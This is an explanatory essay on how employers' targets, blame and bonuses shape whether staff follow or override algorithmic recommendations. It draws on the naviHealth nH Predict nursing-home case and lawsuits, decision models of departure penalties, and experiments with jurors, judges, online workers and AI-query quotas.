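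The company's algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. Staff enter the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software then compares the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million to estimate a discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes at the time showed that she couldn't dress herself or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

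This kind of forecast predicts how long a patient is likely to stay, which may differ from how long they need to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches algorithmic bias, told STAT that the length of past stays also depended on family support, the layout of people's homes and what they could afford. Patients who are sicker than the average for their comparison group will tend to need longer stays than forecast.

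The staff who might disagree are care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, whom STAT calls case managers. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) puts their number at about 2,000, including 1,500 who handle patients already in a facility. According to the company, a coordinator may approve more care but not refuse it, and sends doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who alone can deny coverage. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose the date of the next review, and the medical directors don't rely on it. Under these rules, requiring a physician's decision protects the patient, because coordinators can extend a stay without one.

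Former staff gave STAT a different account. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained in internal messages that physician reviewers were ending coverage for patients whom the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. When staff complained about one reviewer, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The supervisor told them to keep documenting their cases and said some poor decisions were inevitable because so many cases were complicated. A senior manager later told STAT that the company had not known about these complaints.

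Several of the former employees found nH Predict useful and objected only to how managers applied it. They said supervisors resisted attempts to extend care past the predicted date and questioned whether staff who kept trying needed retraining. A training document from around 2020 gave coordinators a reply to use when a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to explain that the forecast was based on similar patients across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The script put the burden of proof on the nurse, though the company described it as a way to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

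The company then set a target for 2022 of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected, according to internal documents that STAT obtained. For 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. One document listed a variance of "<1% overall" among an individual case manager's goals for the year, and a staff presentation charted case managers' monthly results against the target. The case managers met the target early in 2023 and exceeded it by the summer. Managers also told coordinators to discuss the predicted date with each patient and the facility's clinicians on the first visit and again a day or two before a denial. Coordinators had to log each conversation, and managers audited the logs.

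Three former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules supported the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one to speak under her own name, said the company put her on a performance plan and dismissed her in spring 2023 for missing several goals, including the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. She said supervisors also tracked how many of each coordinator's patients appealed, and told her that her number was too high.

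UnitedHealth rejected the claim that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It said that medical directors make denials under Medicare's criteria and that it judges staff on many factors. But its spokesperson did not dispute the 1% target. She said it was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors would look into why someone missed it. The dispute is about what managers used the target for and what happened to staff who missed it.

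For some patients, naviHealth also took away its staff's power to approve care. Until November 2023, the nurses and therapists who handled requests for nursing-home rehabilitation had to refer a request to a physician if the patient had an open wound, and in most cases if the patient already lived in a nursing home. One current and one former employee said the physicians nearly always refused. The company rejected that description but said it did not know its own denial rates. These restrictions came from written rules rather than nH Predict. When managers withdrew the rules, they told staff to use more discretion. The company said a review had found that many of the cases didn't need a physician.

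### What a margin of 1% allows

According to the documents STAT obtained, the company applied the target to the combined stays of all of a case manager's patients. If ten patients had forecasts totalling 100 days, together they could stay no more than 101. In that example the target was only an upper limit, so a case manager would not miss it if patients left early. If the target had applied to each patient separately, a 20-day forecast would have had a margin of 14.4 hours at 3% and 4.8 hours at 1%. A nursing home could use up 4.8 hours waiting for a relative to arrive with a car.

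Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients over some period, each with a forecast of 20 days. The forecasts total 1,000 days, so the 1% margin is 10 days. If one patient stays 30 days, the whole margin is used up, and the other 49 must average no more than 20. The spokesperson said the company would not apply the target to any individual patient's care, and a coordinator could let one patient stay ten days longer. But the next patient who needed extra time would take the coordinator over the limit.

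Chance alone would often do the same. If nH Predict is right on average, every patient stays exactly as long as they should, and individual stays vary independently around the forecast with a standard deviation of 8 days, then the total for 50 patients has a standard deviation of about 57 days, far more than the 10-day margin.

| | 3% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for one 20-day forecast | 14.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
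| Margin for 50 such patients | 30 days | 10 days |
| Chance of exceeding it by luck alone | about 30% | about 43% |

A coordinator who made no mistakes would miss the 1% target in more than two periods out of five. Across 1,500 coordinators with the same caseload, however, the margin would be 15,000 days and the standard deviation only about 2,200, so chance would almost never cause a miss. A 1% target can therefore be reasonable for monitoring a whole company but poor for judging one employee, which is why the conflict between the spokesperson's account and Lynch's matters. If supervisors used the number mainly as a company-wide measure, a miss would usually mean that the forecasts or the patients had changed. If they held individuals to it, they were often disciplining employees who had missed it by chance.

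The 3% and 1% targets may also not be directly comparable. The 2023 document included "short stays", in which a patient soon goes back to hospital or chooses to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. Counting these patients would make the target easier to meet, because someone with a forecast of 20 days who returns to hospital on day five gives the coordinator 15 spare days. The coordinator's figure would then improve when a patient relapsed and worsen when one recovered slowly.

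### The lawsuits

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth on 14 November 2023, the day STAT reported the 1% target. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the forecast. The allegation about staff adds little to the press reports, because the plaintiffs cite STAT for it once and elsewhere plead it "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it.

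The plaintiffs also claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure that other accounts of the case often repeat. They base it on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. But they say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, an estimate they take from a study of a different type of insurance. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, leaving 998 unreviewed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how often denials are wrong overall, and even weaker evidence of how accurate the forecasts are.

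In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two contract claims go ahead. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions. The company then tried to limit the documents it had to hand over, but in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The magistrate judge considered any change in incentives or discipline after nH Predict was introduced to be directly relevant to the case, but did not require the company to produce the algorithm's source code.

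In the order, the judge made no finding that managers punished anyone for disagreeing with the algorithm, and expressly left whether nH Predict decides coverage for a later stage. The judge cited a US Senate investigation to show why older records were relevant. The investigation reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, but the judge did not rule on what had caused the rise.

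By August 2026 the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected customers. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence for that request. The two sides were also arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence about insurance prices filed with regulators, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The documents on pay and discipline may eventually show how supervisors used the target, but no court had yet ruled on it.

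Customers of Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, brought a similar class action, *Barrows v. Humana*. Humana responded that only physicians make its denials, which is also UnitedHealth's position. Even if that is true of both companies, coordinators may not have felt free to recommend a longer stay. A physician may see only the cases a coordinator sends and the notes the coordinator had time to write.

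### When an override disrupts other people's work

An override sometimes causes problems for colleagues. In the interviews described earlier, a supply-chain analyst told Lee and colleagues of their frustration with people who ignored the software's output, because "it breaks everything for everyone else". Suppose the software sends a lorry to one depot and a planner diverts it to another that is running low. The planner may be right about which depot needs the goods more, but a crew at the first depot is still waiting to unload.

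Staff lower in the hierarchy often saw only their own assignments and had little say in the plan they were disrupting. A crew member at a chain also missed the conversations with managers and co-workers that the scheduling system had replaced, where staff used to ask questions and negotiate exceptions. If a planner can't warn anyone about a diverted lorry, a sensible override will surprise the depot staff.

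Workers in these jobs also found that colleagues presumed the software was correct. The recruiting director who had to explain himself to his team said that, once a recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Only five of the 16 interviewees worked with software in this managerial role, and only the analyst made the point about disruption. That point is plausible for schedules and deliveries, but the study can't show how common the problem is.

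The argument is much weaker where each case stands alone. When the loan officer approves an applicant, nobody else's application changes. Medically, two patients in different nursing homes don't affect each other either. But naviHealth's target counted both toward one total, so a coordinator who kept the first patient for an extra week had less room to extend the second patient's stay. A target can therefore create a trade-off between otherwise separate cases, and give an employer a reason to call one patient's longer stay a burden on the rest.

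### Why some limits are reasonable

Review takes time even when it finds nothing. If the loan officer's time costs the bank 45 euros an hour, the forty minutes spent on the file cost 30 euros, far less than the 500 euros the approval was worth on average. But the officer didn't know in advance which file contained the letter. If one declined file in 20 holds something that justifies an override, the bank spends 600 euros on reviews to gain 500. It breaks even at about one in 17. The operations manager could therefore be right that the bank loses money by looking for overrides, even if every override was correct.

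Her calculation supports limiting which files officers review, rather than how many times they override. An officer who has used up the month's overrides may still spend forty minutes on a file before declining the applicant, which takes just as much time and loses the bank the loan. The target saves time only if officers stop reading files. The bank would do better to have them open only files with extra documents attached. If one in four of those justified an override, finding each good loan would cost 120 euros in review time.

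Zalando's trial of a complete ban on overrides partly supports the operations manager. The ban didn't measurably change profit, so the average override may not have been worth the time spent on it. The better overrides did raise profit, though, which is again a reason to be selective.

Discretion can also be inconsistent. The weaker bail judges became harsher after an unrelated violent case, and no employer would want to protect that as professional judgement. Managers may also use their discretion to avoid an unpleasant task. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, in which 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee. An algorithm recommended a high rating to some managers and a low one to others, and each could use it or rely on their own judgement. About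 60% used the recommendation when it was high, compared with about 42% when it was low. Reluctance to use the low rating was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, rather than with a belief that the algorithm was faulty.

An adherence target might not reveal this. If the algorithm rates nine of a manager's ten staff highly, the manager can accept those nine ratings, reject the tenth and still have an adherence rate of 90%. A dashboard would have to show separately how often the manager accepts high and low ratings. Humphreys similarly advises organisations to look for patterns of selective override.

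The researchers also tested a remedy that leaves managers free to disagree. When the rating was low, letting managers change the final score made no difference to how many used the algorithm, but letting them change how much weight it gave to different parts of the customer feedback raised use to 63%, about the same as for high ratings. Managers who could change the weights felt they understood how the algorithm reached its result. The experiment doesn't show that their ratings became more accurate, because an imaginary employee has no true rating. Managers may also adjust the weights until they get the answer they want.

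### How staff meet a quota

When an employer sets a numerical target, staff may find an easier way to reach it than the employer intended. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a large Chinese medical-device company that wanted its employees to use an internal AI assistant. Only 14.8% had tried it after a month. From April 2025 the company required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned those who fell short and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

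This quota measured only use of the assistant, so a query counted even if the employee thought the answer absurd and ignored it. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about overrides, but it shows in unusual detail how people behave when managers count something.

Many more people tried the assistant, and the share who had used it at least once reached 59.1% by the end of June. But 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of each month. Gong and colleagues, who had the full text of the queries, found that 31% either repeated one the employee had already asked that month or were unrelated to work.

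After branches complained that the quota took too much time, headquarters halved it to 100 in July. Some branches read the memo announcing the change as only a guideline, so 19 branches switched at once, others followed later, and 15 kept the old quota until at least December. This confusion let the researchers compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task queries. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, which was not statistically significant.

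The researchers had sales figures for sales staff in only eight branches. Monthly sales rose by 7% among these staff, but the researchers can't say whether this was because staff had more time for customers or because they used the assistant better. The evidence on queries is stronger, and shows that much of the additional use managers saw on their screens under the higher quota was worthless.

Staff with an adherence target also have easy ways to meet it. They can stop looking for reasons to disagree, or override the algorithm only when someone is likely to complain. Where they enter the data themselves, as naviHealth's coordinators do, they could describe a patient as slightly frailer to get a longer forecast, though neither STAT nor the plaintiffs report that anyone did. Former staff did tell STAT that the company had coordinators time their reviews so that patients could leave on the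 exact day nH Predict had projected. If this brings actual stays closer to the forecasts, the algorithm will appear more accurate.

These adjustments harm different people. An employee who types the same question thirty times wastes some of the employer's time. A coordinator who decides not to ask for another week of care saves time but leaves the patient worse off. The company could also find the wasted queries easily afterwards because it had stored every one, whereas a request that the coordinator never makes appears in the records as adherence.

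## Blame and reward for staff who depart from a recommendation

If a loan officer at a hypothetical bank overrides the model to approve an applicant who has a letter from an insurer, and the applicant defaults, the compliance manager can blame the officer. The officer would have attracted no attention by following the model. An officer who expects this has a reason to follow the model even when they have relevant information that was not included in it.

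In several experiments, evaluators punished people for going against an algorithm. But members of the public showed no such pattern when they evaluated a fictional judge, and in a field experiment workers tried not to look as though they followed an algorithm too readily.

### How a penalty changes decisions

The departure penalty is the extra loss a person suffers when they go against a recommendation and the decision turns out badly. An employer may create it deliberately, as former naviHealth staff described, or it may come from how people assign blame after something goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model its effect on someone choosing between a cautious option and a risky one, such as declining or approving a loan.

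Let p be the chance of a bad outcome as the person sees it, after taking the recommendation into account. Needless caution costs c1, and a risk that goes wrong costs c2. If the algorithm advised caution, a risk that goes wrong costs the person a further d, the departure penalty. Caution is a mistake when the outcome would have been good, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. The expected cost of the risk is p × (c2 + d). The person therefore takes the risk only if p is below

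c1 / (c1 + c2 + d)

If c1 and c2 both equal 1, the threshold is one half without a penalty and one third with a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore changes the decision whenever the person puts the chance of a bad outcome between one third and one half. In those cases they have already considered the algorithm's advice and still think the risk is worth taking, but they choose caution to protect themselves.

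At the invented bank, where c1 is 1,000 euros and c2 is 9,000, the officer who has read the letter estimates a 5% chance of default, below the 10% threshold. If the officer felt the bank's gains and losses as their own, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 euros to make them decline the loan. If instead the officer's bonus rises or falls by only 1% of what the bank makes or loses, c1 is 10 euros and c2 is 90, and any penalty above 100 euros is enough. Most employees have a small personal stake in each decision, so even an unpleasant meeting with the compliance manager could outweigh it.

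McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for a penalty for needless caution when the algorithm recommended taking the risk. With all the costs equal to 1, this would raise the threshold from one half to two thirds. The bank would find this penalty hard to impose, because nobody learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. It will therefore blame officers mostly for lending against the model's advice and seldom for refusing loans the model recommended.

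One of the paper's examples can be used to calculate how many extra mistakes a penalty causes. An employee and an algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm advises caution when its own number is above one half. With c1 and c2 equal to 1 and no penalty, the employee should ignore that advice when their own number is below one quarter. With a penalty of 1, they ignore it only when their number is below one sixth. Over 1,200 cases in which the algorithm advises caution, the penalty makes the employee switch from taking the risk to being cautious in 100. Caution prevents a bad outcome in about 42 of those cases but is a mistake in the other 58, so the employee's total mistakes rise from 150 to about 167.

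A large enough penalty for departing from a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving no recommendation at all. Suppose good and bad outcomes are equally common, an employee working alone is right 80% of the time, and the algorithm's advice is no better than a coin toss. If both kinds of error count equally (c1 = c2 = 1), a penalty above 3 will stop the employee from taking a risk against the advice. The employee will then be wrong 50% of the time in the half of cases where the algorithm advises caution, and still wrong 20% of the time in the other half, so the overall error rate rises from 20% to 35%.

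McLaughlin and Spiess suggest making the algorithm advise caution less often. In the example with random numbers, the best policy is to advise caution in 47% of cases instead of 50%, but this undoes only about a nineteenth of the harm the penalty causes. They also suggest giving no recommendation in borderline cases, which may help more because staff then have nothing to depart from. An organisation that can reduce the penalty will usually gain more by doing so than by adjusting the algorithm.

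Evidence from US bail courts suggests that a recommendation can affect decisions beyond the information it provides. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40%. Albright has suggested that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the recommendation was lenient. That would be a reward for following the recommendation rather than a penalty for departing from it. Either would increase adherence, so judges' decisions alone can't show which one they were responding to.

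### Managers who cut bonuses

In a laboratory experiment, Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam tested how managers treat staff who depart from a recommendation. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* covered the study in January 2025. Only a press release about the study, distributed by ResponseSource, is public. The paper is available on request, and the release does not include the number of participants or the size of the bonus cuts.

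In one experiment, decision-makers received a recommendation from an AI model and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Other participants acted as managers and set the decision-makers' bonuses. Depending on the version of the experiment, a manager could see all of the recommendations, one of them or none. Managers gave smaller bonuses to people who had departed from the advice, even when departing from it was the better decision and led to a better outcome. The researchers conclude that fear of a lower bonus makes staff follow poor advice, which makes their decisions worse.

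Cutting someone's bonus for a successful departure is harsher than the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which applies only after a bad outcome. If c1 and c2 both equal 1, a penalty of one third on every departure would lower the threshold from one half to one third. A penalty applied only after bad outcomes would have to be three times as large to have the same effect. If the penalty on every departure were greater than 1, staff would never take a risk against advice, even when they were certain it would turn out well.

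The most useful result for employers would be the differences between the versions, which would show whether managers pay less for the same decision when they know it contradicted the AI. The press release doesn't include those differences, but it does include the researchers' advice to encourage employees to depart from recommendations they disagree with. Employers should be careful with that advice, since most of the overrides at the car-parts retailer and by the bail judges made results worse. Removing a penalty for good departures is easier to justify than encouraging departures in general.

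### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

Research on medical malpractice provides better-documented evidence of a penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, there were 1,334 participants, all adults living in the United States. They read about two radiologists being sued by patients or their families. One had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

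The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. One group read nothing about AI. Two groups read that an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and one of these learned the system's false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that do contain an abnormality. The other two read that the AI had found the abnormality, and one of these learned its false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false.

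| What jurors read about the AI | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with its false omission rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but the share of jurors who blamed them ranged from a third to three quarters. Compared with having no AI, that share was about 6 percentage points lower when the AI agreed with the radiologist and almost 19 points higher when it disagreed. Telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced blame in both situations, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports this effect for cases where the AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right until they see evidence of its mistakes.

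A rough calculation shows how this could lead a radiologist to order more follow-up scans. Suppose that missing a bleed is 19 times as bad for the radiologist as ordering a needless follow-up, so a follow-up is worth ordering when the chance of a bleed is above 5%. If the radiologist's only concern is the risk of losing a lawsuit, and verdicts follow the jurors' votes, then a flag from the AI makes a miss 1.5 times as bad as before, and the threshold falls to about 3.4%. Flagged patients with a risk between 3.4% and 5% would have follow-up scans that the radiologist considers unnecessary.

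Juries also see an unusual selection of cases. If an AI system flags 100 scans, a radiologist may rightly dismiss 80 of the flags and wrongly dismiss two. Only the two mistakes can lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed, and the AI was right in both. The AI's false discovery rate gives jurors some idea of the 80 cases they never see.

Bernstein and colleagues' next experiment, published in 2026, varied how the radiologist worked. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a hypothetical lawsuit over a 50-year-old patient. The AI had flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared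 with 53% when the radiologist had looked at it twice.

The radiologist gave the same wrong answer in both versions, so jurors were responding to how the radiologist had reached it. But a second look takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy the software. According to AJMC (2026), the experiment can't predict real verdicts, and a second look may not protect a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

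Jurors differ from employers in ways that could make them harsher or kinder. They see one case, in which a patient was harmed, and they never have to work with the radiologist again. An employer can review hundreds of the radiologist's other scans, but may also worry about its own liability. The experiments measure how members of the public assign blame after an injury, and radiologists may fear that blame whatever their hospital thinks of them.

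### Ratings by doctors and the public

Doctors also judge each other more favourably when an AI system supports the decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while in the United States a lay jury usually decides.

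All participants read about a case in which a dose of chemotherapy harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. All three groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it when the AI recommended the standard dose, but the two decisions received similar ratings when it recommended a non-standard dose.

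These comparisons vary both whether the doctor followed the AI and whether the doctor followed normal practice. A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both, while one who rejects advice to give a non-standard dose follows normal practice. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates the two effects.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
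|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| German physicians | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| German adults | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

For the same dose, the doctor was always rated higher on average if the AI had agreed. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. Among US adults, it was about 0.4 points for either dose, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The penalty was modest, and most participants still rated the doctor above the middle of the scale. The US results match those of an earlier survey, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which ran in March 2020.

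The German physicians penalised a doctor for disagreeing with the algorithm mainly when the doctor gave a non-standard dose. Their ratings suggest that following established practice can protect someone who departs from an algorithm. The bank's loan officer lacks this protection because the lending policy and the model both recommend declining the applicant.

### Judges and online workers

Survey experiments found no extra blame for a judge who departed from an algorithm's recommendation. In 2021, researchers had about 2,800 US adults read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another accident and killed a pedestrian. Some participants read that an algorithm had recommended probation and the judge had agreed. Others read that it had recommended prison and the judge had disagreed. A comparison group read that the judge had decided alone.

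Participants blamed the judge about 9% more than the comparison group did if they read that the judge had followed the algorithm, and about 6% more if they read that the judge had gone against it. The difference between the two increases was too small to distinguish from chance, and a further survey of about 1,400 adults in 2022 found that neither choice significantly affected blame. Blame was much the same when the advice came from a human probation officer rather than an algorithm. Any extra blame for departing from the advice rather than following it was too small to detect, and following it did not protect the judge from blame.

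The further survey partly explains this. Some respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up a responsibility of the office, and they blamed the judge more for it. When the judge had gone against the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more than those with the least. A population with both kinds of people can show almost no penalty on average.

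Staff may have a reason not to follow an algorithm. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort blurred images into 16 categories. For each of 50 images, a worker chose a category and then saw an AI recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could switch. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. A human-resources specialist would review their results and help decide who could return for the same task at double the pay.

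For a randomly chosen group of workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the others, she also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see, and that she was told to judge only how accurate they were likely to be in another session with the same AI. Making switches visible still reduced them from 30.5% of images to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

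Over 50 images, workers whose switches to the recommended answer were visible each made about two fewer switches and got about 1.4 fewer answers right, so most of the extra recommendations they turned down would have helped. Even the workers with more privacy would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Workers whose switches were visible spent two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

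Almog describes the decision to switch to the AI's answer with a threshold like the one for the departure penalty. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever they are less confident in their own answer than in the AI's. If each visible switch counts against them, they will switch only when their confidence is lower by some margin. To estimate that margin, Almog asked returning workers to rate other people's results. These raters penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, although their own earnings depended on picking accurate partners. If workers expected the specialist to be equally strict, they would switch only when their confidence was more than about 33 percentage points below the AI's. A worker who was 55% sure would then keep their own answer even if the AI was right 85% of the time.

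Workers seemed to fear looking unsure of themselves. After the task, Almog let them choose one strength to show on their public profile: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When workers learned that the profile would also show whether they relied on AI more than average, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their good work history didn't reduce the effect on switching. The experiment shows what workers feared and how other workers judged them, but it doesn't establish that professional managers would judge them the same way.

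### Why the results differ

The evaluators in these studies had different information. A mock juror sees one departure and the harm that followed it. The specialist in Almog's experiment saw totals for 50 images, which show more about the worker than about any one decision. If two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more answers right unaided. Comparing how often they switched is therefore a reasonable way to judge who would do better without AI, but the job in this experiment included using AI.

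Evaluators also have to guess what the record leaves out. Riedl, a researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, says that when managers learn that someone used AI but not how, they tend to assume it reduced the person's role. A count of how often workers switch to the AI's answer also doesn't distinguish a worker who copied the AI from one who looked again and saw that it was right. The compliance manager learns more from a file with a copy of the insurer's letter than from an override code, and a note on why the officer accepted a recommendation would be useful in the same way.

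The kind of mistake may explain the difference between judges and radiologists. Knowing that a decision turned out badly doesn't explain it, since both the driver's victim and the stroke patient came to harm. The bleed was already visible on the scan, and the AI's success suggests that a careful radiologist could have found it. If the AI missed it too, that suggests the scan was difficult, so jurors are more forgiving. No one could have foreseen the drunk driver's accident, and an algorithm's warning doesn't prove that the judge overlooked anything. On this account, some of the extra blame on radiologists is reasonable, because the AI's result is evidence of how hard the scan was to read. But this can't explain all of the extra blame, because looking at the scan twice reduced the blame without making the bleed any harder to see.

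Evaluators' expectations of the job probably matter too. Many people think judges should use their own judgement, and the workers in Almog's study believed that someone who works with AI should be confident enough to overrule it. The managers in the laboratory seem to have expected their staff to follow it. These explanations are plausible but untested, because no experiment has shown the same decision to managers, jurors and colleagues while also varying what they can see and whether they know the outcome.

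A loan officer may face pressure both to follow the model and to depart from it. Approving someone the model would decline exposes the officer to blame if the loan defaults, but following the model in every case may make the officer look unnecessary. Declining a few applicants whom the model would approve avoids both problems, because it shows independence and the bank doesn't find out whether those applicants would have repaid. A bank that punishes only visible mistakes but expects some overrides may therefore end up with many needless refusals.

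### Paying for justified departures

Even without blame, staff may follow poor advice because checking it takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Suppose a correct answer earns the person 6 euros, a wrong one costs them 4, and working it out takes effort equivalent to losing 1 euro. A rational person will accept the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right is more than 10 percentage points higher. This margin is the effort, in euros, divided by the sum of the reward and the loss, so it grows when the work is harder or the reward and loss are smaller.

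An employer can remove the margin by paying a bonus for correct answers that staff work out themselves. The bonus should equal the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. If the effort costs 1 euro and the person is right 80% of the time, the bonus is 1.25 euros. But the employer would have to know how much effort each case takes and how likely each person is to be right, and both are difficult to measure.

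Holstein and colleagues tested two simpler bonuses on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. The comparison group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The static bonus group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 if they classified the image themselves. The dynamic bonus group also earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 6 for classifying the image themselves if the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payment was £1.80 in all three schemes.

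| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Classified the image but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer. With the static bonus, many participants chose to classify the image themselves and then entered the answer the AI had already given them. Some of this was probably honest agreement, because people who work through more images will reach the same answer as the AI more often. But participants also wrote that they had chosen to classify images when they agreed with the AI, purely to collect the bonus. The employer then pays for independent work but receives a copy of the AI's answer, much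 as the medical-device company that set a quota for AI queries got repeated questions.

The dynamic bonus reduced this behaviour because it didn't pay for independent work on images where the AI was confident. It also seems to have led people to focus on the images where they had most to add. But the evidence that it improved overall accuracy is weak. The gain was one percentage point, or about 0.09 standard deviations, and 60 people per group wouldn't normally be enough to distinguish an effect that small from chance. Holstein and colleagues report it as significant after giving more weight to participants with more precise results. The changes in how often people accepted the AI's answer were more than ten times as large and are much more reliable.

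Participants with the dynamic bonus also worked more slowly, partly because they found the task more demanding. Multiplying the average number of completed images by average accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus. An employer with a long queue of routine cases might therefore prefer to offer no bonus, while a hospital that cares more about avoiding mistakes might accept slower work, especially on cases where staff usually do better than the AI.

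These bonuses rewarded independent work even when it ended in agreement with the AI. A scheme that pays only for successful departures would encourage bad approvals at the bank. Applicants with a score of 604 repay 88% of the time even without a letter, so an officer would collect the bonus on most of the bad approvals too. The officer who shares 1% of the bank's gains and losses has better incentives, because that officer expects to gain 5 euros by approving the applicant with the letter and to lose 2 euros by approving one without it.

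Even under this arrangement, individual officers can suffer from bad luck. An officer who makes 20 good overrides, each with a 5% chance of default, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one default. If the bank treats that default as misconduct, the departure penalty returns and may easily outweigh the officer's 1% share.

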